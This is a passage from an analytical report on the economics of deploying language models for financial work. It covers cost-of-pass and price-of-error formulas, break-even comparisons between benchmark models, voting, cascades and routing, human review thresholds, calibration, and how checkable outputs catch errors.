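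The case for tolerating errors in a chatbot's advice is much weaker where doing nothing is fairly safe and acting is hard to undo. A saver who knows nothing about pension tax will often leave the pension alone, which costs little in most years. One who receives a confident wrong answer may make a withdrawal and face a large tax charge. If a chatbot gains someone £600 a year by finding a better savings account, a 3.4% yearly chance of causing a £17,500 loss would cancel almost all of that gain on average, and many households could not absorb the loss.

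Even people without a regulated adviser may have access to better advice than a chatbot's. The charity Citizens Advice gives regulated debt advice, and its advisers report that some clients don't believe them because of what a chatbot has said. Coles said that clients had asked advisers whether following odd suggestions from AI had done any harm.

Surveys don't establish how good chatbots' financial advice is. In a survey of 4,000 Americans by the data company JD Power, 40% had used AI to help manage their money in the previous three months. More than a third of those users found its advice helpful, about the same share as for advice from banks, according to Michigan Public's *AI chatbots are offering financial advice. Should you trust them?* (2026). But people in Suzy's position can't tell whether an answer that seemed helpful was right. PBS News' *Take a chatbot’s ‘confidence’ with a grain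 of salt* (2026) cites a survey in which 19% of 2,000 American adults said they had lost more than $100 by following a chatbot's financial advice. The company behind that survey, Pearl.com, runs a professional services platform. The figure also doesn't show how much people lost by following friends or their own instincts.

A randomized trial would provide much better evidence. Researchers could recruit people who have no adviser and give some of them a chatbot, some a session with a human adviser, and the rest nothing beyond their usual sources. After several years, they could compare the groups' savings, missed payments, tax charges and large losses, and report results separately for people in debt and those nearing retirement. The trial would have to be fairly large because the worst outcomes are rare. If 2% of people suffered a serious avoidable loss without advice and 1% did with a chatbot,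 the trial would need about 2,300 people in each of those two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

A cheaper study could first put Saturn's 121 questions to human advisers and to ordinary people with an internet connection. Graders who didn't know the source of each answer could then mark them all by the same criteria. That would show whether a 57% failure rate is bad compared with what people would otherwise rely on, but not what they would do with the answers. Eric So, Andrew Lo and Jillian Ross at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology have begun to study how people respond, using a chatbot they designed to correct users' mistaken financial beliefs, MIT IDE reports. A trial would also need to follow what people did with their money after the conversation.

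## What an error costs against what a run costs

A firm that knows which errors it can tolerate still has to decide how much to spend on avoiding errors. The usual starting point is to plot each model's score against its cost. If one model is both cheaper and more accurate than another, there is no reason to pick the second. The models that remain after this comparison form the Pareto frontier, along which more accuracy always costs more money.

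Most models can be ruled out because another model scores at least as well and costs no more. Vals AI gives scores and costs for 76 models on its Excel Modeling Benchmark, in which agents build financial models in spreadsheets. Only 12 of them were on the frontier on October 20, 2026. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scored 69.37% at $12.06 a task, while GPT-6 Sol scored 71.53% at $1.28. According to Princeton's HAL, a leaderboard for agents, one agent can cost 100 times as much as another and be only 1% better.

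A provider's price list is a poor substitute for the plot because token prices alone don't determine the cost of a task. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra have the same prices per token, but Fable cost $15.93 per task and Astra $5.83. Gemini 3.8 Flash has lower token prices than GPT-6 Sol but cost more than six times as much per task.

The plot rules out the dominated models but doesn't help a firm choose among the rest. Claude Fable 5.1 had the best score on the Excel benchmark, 76.67%. GPT-6 Luna scored 68.52% and cost $0.14 a task. Both are on the frontier. To decide whether eight points of accuracy are worth $15.79 a task, a firm has to put cost and accuracy into the same unit.

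### Cost-of-pass

Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, do this by asking how much a firm would spend to get one correct answer. Suppose each attempt costs C and succeeds with probability R. If the attempts are independent, the first success takes 1/R attempts on average, so a model that is right half the time needs two. The expected spending is

cost-of-pass = C / R.

For Luna this is $0.14 / 0.6852, or about $0.20. For Fable it is $15.93 / 0.7667, or about $20.78. By this measure Luna is about a hundred times better value.

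The formula assumes that somebody recognizes a wrong answer at no cost, throws it away and runs the model again. That is roughly true for a program with a complete set of automatic tests, but an analyst has to check a valuation workbook by hand. If checking costs V dollars per attempt, the formula becomes (C + V) / R. Luna is still cheaper when V is small, but Fable is cheaper once V exceeds about $133, which is 80 minutes of an analyst's time at $100 an hour. Erol and colleagues list checking costs and losses from wrong answers as possible additions to their formula, but leave both out of their main results.

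The assumption that attempts are independent is also doubtful. Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, object that rerunning a model on the same question does not reliably produce a right answer. A model with 69% accuracy may get the same 69 tasks out of 100 right every time and the other 31 wrong every time, so retrying would never help. GPT-5.4 came close to this pattern in BankerToolBench, where it passed nearly the same tasks on each run.

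Erol and colleagues partly avoid this problem by calculating the cost separately for each question and letting a human expert take over wherever the expert is cheaper. The expert's fee then serves as the penalty for failure. When they replaced American wages with Indian ones, cheap models became somewhat more attractive because failures cost less to correct.

Their metric can also give a good score to a useless model. They told a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to answer four-option science questions at random. Its cost-of-pass was $0.0002 per question. The best model that tried to answer had a cost-of-pass of $8.07, which includes the expert's fee on questions the model couldn't solve. Random guessing looks cheap because a quarter of the guesses are right and the formula leaves out the cost of identifying them.

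### The price of an error

Zellinger and Thomson charge for errors directly. They define the price of error as the amount a user would pay to avoid one wrong answer, and the price of latency as the amount the user would pay to get the answer a second sooner. The expected loss on each query is

expected loss = C + λ_L × L + λ_E × (1 − R),

where C is the cost of the run, L is the time it takes, λ_L is the price of latency, and λ_E is the price of error. The best model is the one with the lowest expected loss. (They also include a price for declining to answer, which matters once a system can pass a query to a person.) For a hospital that uses a model to take medical notes, they suggest a price of error above $100 and a price of latency of perhaps $1 a minute. For a search engine on a shopping site, an error might cost $1, but every tenth of a second of delay would matter.

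Leaving latency aside, two models have the same expected loss when

C₁ + λ_E(1 − R₁) = C₂ + λ_E(1 − R₂).

Solving for λ_E gives the break-even price of error:

λ* = (C₂ − C₁) / (R₂ − R₁).

The extra cost of the more accurate model divided by its extra accuracy is what the firm pays for each error it avoids. For Fable and Luna, this is $15.79 / 0.0815, or about $194. Luna is the better choice of the two unless a bad workbook costs the firm more than that.

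The formula also shows why cost-of-pass favored Luna so heavily. If the price of an error equals a model's cost-of-pass, the expected loss equals it too. Ranking models by cost-of-pass therefore amounts to assuming that a wrong answer costs no more than another try. For Luna, this means assuming that a faulty financial model causes a loss of 20 cents.

A firm can choose from more than two models, and including the others changes the answer. The table shows which model on the Excel benchmark has the lowest expected loss at each cost per error.

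| Price of error | Best model | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| About $1 to $38 | GPT-6 Luna | 68.52% | $0.14 |
| $38 to $180 | GPT-6 Sol | 71.53% | $1.28 |
| $180 to $744 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 75.71% | $8.79 |
| Above $744 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 76.67% | $15.93 |

*Calculated from the scores and costs of October 20, 2026, with latency free and each score treated as the chance of a correct workbook.*

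If an error costs $194, Fable ties with Luna, and Sonnet 5.5 beats both. Fable becomes the best choice once an error costs $744, because it costs $7.14 more to run than Sonnet and scores only 0.96 points higher. One failed workbook would cause a gap of about that size, so the $744 figure is very uncertain. Break-even prices are generally unreliable when two scores are close, because they are calculated by dividing the difference in run cost by the difference in score. If the true gap between Fable and Luna were 4 points instead of 8, their break-even price would roughly double, to about $395.

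Five of the 12 models on the frontier, including Claude Opus 5.5, are never the best choice, whatever an error costs. A firm could match Opus 5.5's average cost and get a slightly higher average score by sending some tasks to Sonnet 5.5 and the rest to Fable 5.1.

Latency can matter too, since Fable took about 12 minutes longer per task than Luna. If an analyst sat waiting at a cost of $1 a minute, the break-even price between the two would rise from $194 to about $343. Most analysts would do something else in the meantime, so the cost of latency for a half-hour task is probably close to zero.

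These figures go out of date quickly. Claude Opus 4.7, which had led Vals AI's older question-answering test in May, scored 63.73% on the same leaderboard at $12.76 a task. Luna scored almost five points higher at about a ninetieth of the cost. Erol and colleagues found a similar trend in competition mathematics, where the lowest cost of getting a correct answer halved about every 2.6 months between May 2024 and February 2025.

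Zellinger and Thomson conclude that firms automating meaningful work should usually pick the most powerful model, because a mistake costs far more than running the model. On hard mathematics questions, they found that models that reason at length were worth the extra cost once an error cost more than $0.20 (their abstract gives $0.01), which is about the pay for five minutes of work at $2.40 an hour. But the models they tested cost between 1 and 10 cents a question. An agent that spends half an hour on a workbook costs hundreds of times as much, so for this kind of work, any firm whose errors cost less than several hundred dollars has reason to consider a cheaper model.

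### Partial credit is not a probability

All these break-even prices treat 76.67% as the chance that a workbook is right. The score is the average share of cells and checks that the agent got right, and Vals AI doesn't publish how often a whole workbook was right. If Fable got 16% of workbooks entirely right and Luna 10%, the break-even price between them would be about $263. If the figures were 16% and 14%, it would be about $790.

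The partial-credit calculation makes sense if the cost of repairing a workbook is proportional to the share of checks it fails. The price of error is then the cost of a workbook that fails every check. The benchmark's tasks take an expert at least five hours, and five hours would cost $500 at $100 an hour. At that price of error, Sonnet 5.5 is the best choice. But repair costs are rarely proportional, because finding a wrong input can take much longer than correcting it.

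Finance Agent v2, Vals AI's test of questions about company filings, has results under both scoring rules. According to AllMind, the model that led on August 19 earned 60.60% with partial credit and passed every check on 50.88% of the questions. The partial-credit score matches that of Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 on Vals AI's leaderboard, which lists Muse Spark's cost as $0.77 a question. The October leader, Gemini 4 Argon, earned 65.40% with partial credit and passed every check on 55.79% of the questions, at $4.38 a question.

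The break-even price between these two models is about $75 with partial credit and about $74 with all-pass scoring. The prices are close because both models lost about the same number of points under all-pass scoring, and the formula uses only the gap between them. In June, Vals AI found a fairly steady drop of 11 to 13 points across the leaderboard.

That result doesn't hold everywhere. On MBABench-2.0, different models did better under the two scoring rules, and in Model ML's test, two models with the same average differed in how many workbooks they got fully right. A firm that needs whole files to be right should calculate its break-even price from all-pass scores, and should ask the vendor for them if they aren't on the leaderboard.

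### Estimating the price of an error

Zellinger and Thomson use medical diagnosis to show how to estimate the price of an error. They multiply the cost of a malpractice suit, about $500,000, by the chance that a wrong diagnosis leads to one. They assume that one diagnosis in 100,000 leads to a suit, that two-thirds of suits involve a real error, and that one diagnosis in 100 is wrong. Out of 100,000 diagnoses, 1,000 are therefore wrong, and these lead to an average of two-thirds of a suit. Each wrong diagnosis has a 1 in 1,500 chance of leading to a suit, so the price of an error is about $333.

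The estimate depends heavily on a guess about how common errors are. If 5% of diagnoses were wrong instead of 1%, the same lawsuits would be spread over five times as many errors, and the estimated cost per error would fall to $67. Zellinger and Thomson give "about $1,000" just before a calculation that ends at $333. An estimate like this is accurate to within a factor of ten at best, but as the table above shows, one model can remain the best choice over a fairly wide range of costs per error.

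A firm that advises clients could estimate the cost of an error from compensation payments instead of lawsuits. Suppose it makes 20,000 recommendations a year, and a review of its files suggests that 2% of them, or 400, are unsuitable. It pays compensation in ten cases, at an average of $30,000, and eight of those cases involve a real error. An unsuitable recommendation therefore has an 8 in 400, or 2%, chance of leading to a payment, and costs the firm $600 on average.

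The $600 covers only the firm's cost. The clients who received the other 392 unsuitable recommendations got nothing back, and many may not know they lost money. The medical estimate has the same gap because it leaves out the harm to patients who don't sue. Zellinger and Thomson define the user as the organization that deploys the model, which works well when that organization bears the cost of its own mistakes but badly for advice. If the average unsuitable recommendation costs a client $5,000, a firm that uses $600 will choose a cheaper model than its clients' losses justify. The legal duties that advisers owe are a good reason to use the client's loss instead.

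For internal analysis, most errors cost time, and a few cost a great deal more. Suppose a colleague reviews each workbook and catches 90% of the faulty ones, and each repair takes an hour at $100. Of the faulty workbooks that slip through, one in 50 leads to a loss of $100,000, perhaps because the firm bids too much for a small company. The price of error is then

0.9 × $100 + 0.1 × 0.02 × $100,000 = $90 + $200 = $290.

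At a price of $290 per error, Sonnet 5.5 is the best choice in the table. If reviewers caught 99% of faulty workbooks, the price would fall to $119 and GPT-6 Sol would be the better choice. If a missed error could cost $1 million instead, the price would be $2,090 and Fable would be worth its cost. Better review therefore makes a cheaper model good enough, but the firm has to pay for the review whichever model it uses.

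A single average price also hides differences in severity. The loss formula can include several kinds of error, each with its own probability and price. Suppose two models each get 20% of their workbooks wrong, but a quarter of the first model's faulty workbooks contain a damaging error, one that nobody notices in time, compared with a twentieth of the second's. If a recoverable error costs $100 and a damaging one costs $10,000, the first model's errors cost an average of $515 per workbook and the second's cost $119. Most leaderboards would show the two as equal. Expected loss is also the same for a 1% chance of losing $10 million and a certain loss of $100,000, which is another reason to keep a ceiling on damaging errors.

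### Paying for more attempts

A firm can also pay for more accuracy by running the same model several times. Self-consistency samples several answers to a question and takes the most common one. Shetty and colleagues tested this on the 60 multiple-choice questions in their mock Level III exam. Average accuracy across their 23 models was 61.8% with a plain prompt and 69.6% with a vote among five reasoned answers. The cost rose about 11-fold, from $0.255 to $2.84.

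Whether that is a good deal depends on what the dollar figures refer to. Shetty and colleagues label them "per task" but don't define a task. The plain prompt contains one case, one question and three options, and asks for a single letter in reply. At $3 per million input tokens, $0.255 would pay for 85,000 tokens, far more than any exam case contains. Spread over 60 questions, it would pay for about 1,400 tokens each, a plausible length. The costs are therefore almost certainly for a run of all 60 questions, even though the response times beside them, such as six seconds for the plain prompt, look like times for one question.

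On that reading, the vote produced 4.7 more correct answers for an extra $2.585, or about 55 cents for each error avoided. If the costs were per question, the figure would be about $33. Most mistakes that reach a client or a deal cost more than that.

But most of the gain came from the cheapest part of the change. The plain prompt told the model to give no reasoning, while the vote combined step-by-step reasoning with repeated sampling. A third method, called Self-Discover, had the model plan its reasoning and then answer once. It scored 68.6% for $0.686, or about 11 cents for each error avoided. Going from Self-Discover to a five-sample vote added one point, at about $3.60 per error avoided. Going from three samples to five added half a point, or about 0.3 of a question in 60, at $3.80 per error. Shetty and colleagues did not test a single reasoned answer with the same prompt, so we can't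 tell from their results how much of the gain came from voting.

The essay questions have no options to vote on, so each model rated its own essays and submitted the one it rated highest. With five essays per question, the average score rose from 57.35% to 61.03%. But the grading prompt that Shetty and colleagues print for this step includes the reference answer. An analyst would not have one, and without it a model would probably choose less well among its own drafts. Self-Discover, which had helped on the multiple-choice questions, lowered the essay score to 46.32% and nearly doubled the cost.

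Erol and colleagues found that majority voting brought no economic gain on any of their six sets of questions. This follows from their measure of gain, which is based on the cost-of-pass. A vote among k answers costs k times as much as one answer. It can be right only if at least one of the k answers is right, and the chance of that is at most k times the chance for a single answer. Voting can therefore never lower the cost-of-pass, however much it improves accuracy. Under Zellinger and Thomson's formula, voting can be worth its cost because the formula also counts the value of each avoided error.

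Two other techniques did better on cost-of-pass. Asking a model to criticize and revise its answer lowered the cost by 24.9% on hard science questions but had no effect on competition mathematics. Having the model estimate how many tokens it needed and keep to that budget lowered the cost by up to 66.6%, on school mathematics problems. The second result is relevant to firms whose agents write long intermediate texts for simple lookups.

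### Cascades and routing

Instead of running one model repeatedly, a firm can combine a cheap model with an expensive one. In a cascade, the cheap model answers first, and a query goes on to the expensive model only if the cheap model's confidence is low. How well a cascade works depends almost entirely on whether that confidence is low for the queries the cheap model gets wrong.

Suppose that out of 100 queries a small model gets 30 wrong and a large one gets 20 wrong, and that the small model sends 40 to the large one. If it picks those 40 at random, the cascade makes 26 errors: 18 on the queries the small model keeps and 8 on the ones it sends on. If instead the 40 include 24 of the 30 queries the small model would get wrong, it makes only 6 errors on the queries it keeps. The 40 are then harder than average, so the large model might get 14 of them wrong. The total is 20, the same as for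 the large model alone, but the firm pays the large model's price on only 40% of the queries.

Zellinger and Thomson prove a general formula for this:

cascade error = (1 − d) × e_small + d × e_large + Cov(D, large wrong) − Cov(D, small wrong).

Here d is the share of queries passed on, the two e terms are the models' error rates, and D marks whether the small model passed a query on. The first two terms give the 26 errors that result from passing queries on at random. The third measures how much harder the passed-on queries are than average for the large model, and the fourth measures how strongly the small model tends to pass on the queries it gets wrong. In the example, the total is 0.18 + 0.08 + 0.06 − 0.12 = 0.20.

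With a weaker signal, the savings can be smaller than the cost of the extra errors. If the small model passed only 15 of its 30 errors to the large model, and the large model got 10 of its 40 queries wrong, the cascade would make 25 errors. At the costs of Luna and Fable on the Excel benchmark, the cascade would cost $6.51 a task instead of $15.93. The firm would save $9.42 a task but make five more errors per 100 tasks, which is worthwhile only if an error costs less than about $188.

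Zellinger and Thomson tested cascades on 250 of the hardest questions in a mathematics benchmark, after using another 250 to set the threshold for passing a query from the small model to the large one, Qwen3 235B. The small model judged whether its own answer was correct. When delay cost nothing, the large model alone usually did better than a cascade once an error cost more than $0.10. The main reason to use a cascade was to avoid waiting for the large model. When a minute of delay cost $0.50, an error had to cost more than $10 before the large model alone usually did better, and at $10 a minute it had to cost more than $1,000.

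The cascade with Llama 3.1 405B as its small model did much better than the others. It beat the large model alone at nearly every combination of prices Zellinger and Thomson tried, including at $10,000 per error. This was surprising, because Llama 3.1 405B was less accurate on its own than the much smaller Llama 3.3 70B. But it was better at recognizing its own mistakes. Llama 3.1 405B also graded the answers for the whole study, which may have made its self-checks look more accurate than they were. They think this effect was small, because the model had the reference answer when grading but not when checking itself.

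It is unclear how far this carries over to finance. The questions were mathematical, the models date from 2025 or earlier, and each answer was a single number. A workbook has thousands of cells, and an agent's confidence in it may be a poor guide to its accuracy. If a cascade's error flags were as unreliable as those on MBABench-2.0, it would keep many files that it should have passed on. A firm considering a cascade should first measure how often low confidence from the cheap model coincides with an error on the firm's own tasks.

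A router sends each query to one model without trying another first. Shetty and colleagues recommend this for finance, with small models for simple queries and expensive ones for complex queries, but they did not test such a system. The Excel benchmark's scores by task type give some idea of what a router could achieve.

| | Customer data summaries | Leveraged buyout models | Average cost per task |
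|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 87% | 70% | $15.93 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 86% | 70% | $8.79 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 85% | 28% | $1.15 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 76% | 59% | $0.14 |

On the summaries, Fable beat Claude Haiku 5.5 by only two points, so it would be worth the extra cost only if an error cost more than about $740. On the buyout models, the gap was 42 points and the break-even price was about $35. A firm could send summaries to Haiku and buyouts to Sonnet 5.5 without estimating the model's confidence, because the analyst already knows the type of task. Haiku's overall score of 59.02% does not show that it could be used this way. The break-even prices are rough, since the benchmark has only about seven tasks of each type and the costs are averages over all types, but the difference between them is too large to be due to rounding.

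### The software around the model

The cost and accuracy of a run also depend on the harness that gives the model its tools. Benhenda (2026), in *IPO Finance Agent*, tried the Finance Agent v2 harness on SpaceX's S-1 filing. An S-1 is the registration statement a company files before selling shares to the public, and it is often much longer than an annual report. The harness produced essentially no output.

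That harness splits a filing into fixed-size pieces and searches them without added context. A piece from a footnote may be impossible to interpret on its own because the heading that explains it is many pages away. Benhenda switched to contextual retrieval, in which a language model writes a short description of where each piece belongs in the document and attaches it to the piece before the search software indexes it.

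With this change, four of the six models he tested scored between 77.2% and 79.8% on 70 questions about the filing. Xiaomi's MiMo-2.5 Pro scored 77.2% at $0.05 a question, and Qwen 3.7 Max scored 78.9% at $0.30. Gemini 3.5 Flash, which led Finance Agent v2 at the time, scored 57.9% on that benchmark at $2.51 a question. The new harness seems to have produced higher scores at as little as a fiftieth of the cost.

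Benhenda warns that this is not a controlled comparison. The questions and documents differed, and he did not run the same models on the same questions with and without contextual retrieval. His scoring also lacks the dealbreakers used in Finance Agent v2, which raises his scores. He considers the results consistent with the view that the harness matters a great deal.

The way he built the grading rubrics may also have raised the scores. He drew the facts in them from answers by five of the six tested models, and kept a fact only if models from at least two companies agreed on it. If all five overlooked something important in the filing, the rubric would omit it too, unless the human expert who reviewed the rubrics noticed. The sixth model, Nemotron 3 Ultra, scored lowest at 45.5%, though he had left it out of the rubric process because it failed so often. The grading model, GLM-5.1, came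 from the same company as the top scorer, GLM-5.2.

*AgenticFinBench* provides better evidence that the harness matters. The same model's scores in two products were 17 points apart, which is more than the gap between the first and thirtieth models on the Excel benchmark. A firm with long documents could therefore gain more from improving its search software than from paying for a better model. It can check by running one cheap model on the same questions with the old and new software.

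## Declining to answer and human review

The cost formulas so far treat every answer as either right or wrong. A system can also abstain, or decline to answer, usually so that a person can handle the query. *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (2026) credits the idea of abstention to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow. Candidates have no reason to abstain on the CFA exams, which don't penalize wrong answers, but an analyst who guesses a covenant ratio may cost a lender far more than one who admits that the figure is missing.

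### When to pass a query to a person

Zellinger and Thomson add abstention to their formula for expected loss by giving it a price, the most a user would pay to avoid getting no answer. When a person takes over the query, that price is roughly the cost of the person's time. Suppose the model has already written an answer, so the firm has paid for the run either way. Let p be the probability that the answer is wrong, λ_E the price of error and c the cost of a review. Using the answer unchecked costs p × λ_E on average, and having a person review it costs c. Review is therefore cheaper when

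p > c / λ_E.

If a review costs $60 (36 minutes at $100 an hour) and an error costs $5,000, the threshold is 1.2%. If an error cost only $200, the threshold would be 30%, and the analyst would review only the most doubtful answers.

At a threshold of 1.2%, a person has to check nearly all serious work done by today's models. Even the model that scored highest in October on Vals AI's questions about company filings failed at least one check on 44% of them. At this threshold, a firm can leave some answers unchecked only if the model can identify a group of answers that it almost never gets wrong.

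### Reviewers who miss errors

The rule assumes that the reviewer catches every error. If the reviewer catches only a share r, a reviewed answer costs c + p(1 − r)λ_E on average, and the threshold rises to c / (r × λ_E). The table shows what remains when a model gives 1,000 answers, 50 of them wrong, and a person reviews every answer at $60 each.

| Errors the reviewer catches | Errors left | Cost of reviews and remaining errors | Threshold |
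|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 50 | $250,000 | |
| 100% | 0 | $60,000 | 1.2% |
| 80% | 10 | $110,000 | 1.5% |
| 50% | 25 | $185,000 | 2.4% |

Even the weakest reviewer in the table is worth the money, but one who catches 80% of the errors still leaves $50,000 of losses.

Reviewers also sometimes change a right answer into a wrong one. If they do this to a share f of the right answers, the threshold becomes

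(c / λ_E + f) / (r + f).

With r at 80%, an f of only 1% raises the break-even error rate from 1.5% to 2.7%. Below that rate, review costs the firm more than it saves.

*Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) reports a simulation of this problem with environmental data. Without review, the system was right 92.7% of the time. Passing cases to a reviewer who was 95% accurate raised its accuracy to 93.6%, but a 90% accurate reviewer lowered it to 91.3%. Giving the system information about the reviewer's reliability reduced costs because it then sent fewer cases for review, but accuracy still fell to 84.2% with a 70% accurate reviewer.

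### The risk-coverage curve

If a system ranks its answers by confidence and passes the least confident ones to a person, its error rate on the rest should fall. A risk-coverage curve plots this error rate against coverage, the share of queries the system answers itself.

Cacioli (2026), in *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals*, drew these curves for 20 models on 524 general cognitive tasks. Cacioli asked each model whether it would keep or withdraw each answer and whether it would bet on it, then ranked the answers by these replies.

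| Model | Error rate, all answers | Most confident 80% | Most confident 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.3% | 3.4% | 2.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.6% | 4.3% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.7% | 5.0% | 5.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 14.7% | 18.3% | 29.0% |

*Calculated from Cacioli's accuracy figures.*

Sonnet made fewer errors on the answers it was more confident in, so abstaining on the others can lower its error rate. On its most confident 30% of answers, the error rate was 1.3%, still just above the 1.2% threshold in the example. That figure is an average, so the error rate was probably higher among the least confident answers in the group.

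Gemini 3.1 Pro had a lower error rate than Sonnet over all the tasks, but its confidence was useless for choosing which answers to review. It kept almost all its answers, and the few it withdrew were right as often as those it kept. DeepSeek-R1 tended to be more confident when it was wrong. Only 25.3% of the answers it kept were right, against 98.6% of those it withdrew. A firm that noticed this could filter out errors very well by using the withdrawn answers and reviewing the rest. Otherwise, it would pay people to review mostly right answers while mostly wrong ones went out.

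Even Sonnet's signal was no better than chance on one of the six kinds of task, so a curve drawn for one kind may not hold for another.

### Calibration

A risk-coverage curve depends only on how a model ranks its answers by confidence, but the threshold rule also needs accurate probabilities. If a model is well calibrated, about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are correct. Suppose a model reports 99% confidence in every answer but is right only 85% of the time. Its reported 1% chance of error is below the 1.2% threshold, so the rule sends no answers to a person. Each answer carries an expected loss of $750, which a $60 review could have mostly prevented.

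Evidence on how well general-purpose models judge their own confidence is mixed. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 leading models for their confidence and scored them by the squared gap between confidence and outcome. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several models did worse than a baseline that guesses at random and reports its true chance of being right. But *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that accuracy rises strongly with reported confidence, especially for reasoning models. Both findings can be true, because a model's confidence can be informative without being a probability that a firm can put straight into a formula.

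A firm can often correct poorly calibrated confidence by grouping past answers by reported confidence and using each group's observed error rate instead, but this takes many answers. *ICBCBench* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a test of financial research built with more than 40 institutions, sorts answers by confidence into groups of ten and compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy. The public test has only 40 questions scored this way in each language, which makes four groups. When the true accuracy is 80%, chance alone typically moves the measured accuracy of a group of ten by about 13 percentage points, so even a perfectly calibrated model would look badly calibrated.

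In finance, a model's confidence has often been a poor guide to whether its answers are right. In one set of questions about financial reports in *Improved LLM Agents for Financial Document Question Answering* (2025), the stronger of two models was confident in 88.9% of its answers. It was right on 75.0% of those and on 54.5% of the others. Passing every unconfident answer to a person would have left the model with an error rate of 25% on the remaining answers, only slightly below its rate of about 27% on all of them.

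Wang (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, measured a model's confidence by how consistently it gave the same answer. Three small open models answered about 6,100 questions that require calculations from company filings, and for each answer under study, Wang sampled the model eight more times. When all eight samples agreed with the original answer, it was still wrong 15% to 23% of the time, depending on the model. Self-consistency can't flag these errors, because the model gives the same wrong answer every time.

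Wang then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict errors from the numbers a model computes internally while it writes. One of the models, Qwen3-8B, got about 30% of the questions wrong. Reviewing the 20% of its answers the probe rated most doubtful would catch 45% of the errors, compared with 37% if the model rated its own answers and 20% if the answers were chosen at random. About 21% of the unreviewed answers would still be wrong.

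Larger models make fewer mistakes, and Wang had turned off Qwen's reasoning mode, so these rates are probably too high for current commercial systems. A firm also can't use a probe on a model it reaches only through a vendor's interface. The probes lost accuracy when Wang moved them from one set of financial questions to another. *Reliable Financial Named Entity Recognition Under Domain Shift* (2026), which concerns software that finds names in financial text, similarly reports that simple probability scores were hard to beat on familiar text but not when the type of text changed. A bank that sets its threshold on annual reports should therefore reset it before using the system on loan agreements.

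### Questions the documents can't answer

Sometimes a model should decline to answer because the material it was given doesn't contain the answer. Kamble, Russak and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Expect the Unexpected* with 220 cases drawn from 10-K filings. They gave 24 models the right filing, an unrelated one, or none. A model given an unrelated filing or none passed if it declined without making anything up.

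| Model | Acceptable answer, right filing | Declined properly, unrelated filing | Declined properly, no filing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3-mini | 98% | 67% | 51% |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 52% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94% | 51% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 95% | 89% | 68% |
| Palmyra-Fin | 96% | 95% | 66% |

The five models perform almost the same when given the right filing, but they differ when there is no answer to find. o3-mini, which had the best combined score for handling badly worded questions and badly scanned filings, made things up in 41% of the cases where it should have declined. It did worse when the user wanted a piece of writing, such as a blog post, and handled only 27% of those requests properly.

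Kamble and colleagues work for Writer, which makes Palmyra-Fin, the model with the best overall score. Qwen2.5-32B scored almost as high, so the finding that models differ greatly doesn't depend on Writer's product. However, the judge was another Qwen model, which may have raised the Qwen models' scores. Ordinary software can detect a failed upload before the model sees the question. An unrelated filing is harder to detect, and a user who doesn't know the document may not notice it either.

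These models date from early 2025 or before. *Show Your Work* (Nandula, 2026) gave ten small open models 1,000 questions about recent filings from 45 American companies, with three pages for each question. In 125 cases the pages did not contain the figure, and the models declined to answer in between 77.6% and 100% of them. The prompt allowed "not found" as an answer, which may explain part of the improvement and is easy for a firm to copy.

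Declining unanswerable questions is not enough by itself. Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 declined all 125 of them but got only 42.3% of the answerable ones right. Qwen3.5-9B declined 124 and got 82.7% of the answerable ones right, so a model can be cautious without losing much usefulness.

A model can also decline to answer without identifying what is missing from the question. One version of *RealFin* omits a condition from each question, so the correct choice is "none of the above". OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B chose it on 89.1% of the English questions, with an average confidence of 95.7%, but its explanation identified the missing condition only 20.7% of the time. The high scores on this test are less reassuring because an analyst told only that a question has no answer must still work out which fact is missing, such as the depreciation method, before finding it.

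### What makes an output checkable

Nandula's models also had to give the page for each figure and quote the passage that contained it. Software then checked whether the passage was on the page and included the number. This caught many wrong answers cheaply, but between 16 and 167 of every 1,000 answers, depending on the model and setup, were wrong and still passed.

In the simplest setup, 57% of these had the wrong unit or scale, and another 30% came from the right line but the wrong column. For example, when asked for Bank of America's net change in derivatives over nine months, Qwen3.5-9B quoted the correct line, which contains four separate numbers, but chose −2,874 instead of 3,145. A linked source therefore helps only if the reviewer also reads the column heading and the units.

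Telling a model that it had failed a check and letting it try again raised accuracy by up to 3.9 points. These retries never reduced the number of wrong answers that passed the check, and they clearly increased it for four models, because a model can pass by finding some line that contains its wrong number. Reasoning modes reduced the number of wrong answers that passed for all five ranked models that had one.

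Live formulas in a workbook let a reviewer change an input and see whether the result changes. This test would have immediately exposed the pasted figures in the Datadog merger model. Stated assumptions help reviewers find errors that formulas don't reveal. If an agent compares profit figures that use two different definitions, the arithmetic can be correct, but a note on the definitions lets the reviewer question the comparison. AB magazine's *AI content review is crucial*, an article from the accountants' body ACCA, adds that reviewers should check inputs and sources by hand and do an analytical review, which compares figures with expected values. It argues that such a review would have revealed a US$200 billion error by EY Canada, though this is easier to conclude in hindsight.

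Checking uses up part of the time that a model saves. If a task takes H hours by hand, a check takes V hours, and a share q of the outputs need redoing from scratch, the model saves time only when

V < (1 − q) × H.

In Krumdick and colleagues' comparison, professionals took 18.3 hours to build a financial model. Two of GPT-5.4's ten files needed rebuilding, so checking each file could take up to 14.6 hours before the time saving disappeared. Six of Claude Opus 4.6's ten files needed rebuilding, which lowers the limit to 7.3 hours. A ten-minute lookup leaves far less time for checking. The check may take one minute if the answer links to the right page, but the model saves no time if the reviewer has to search the filing again.

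### What surveys show about errors that get through

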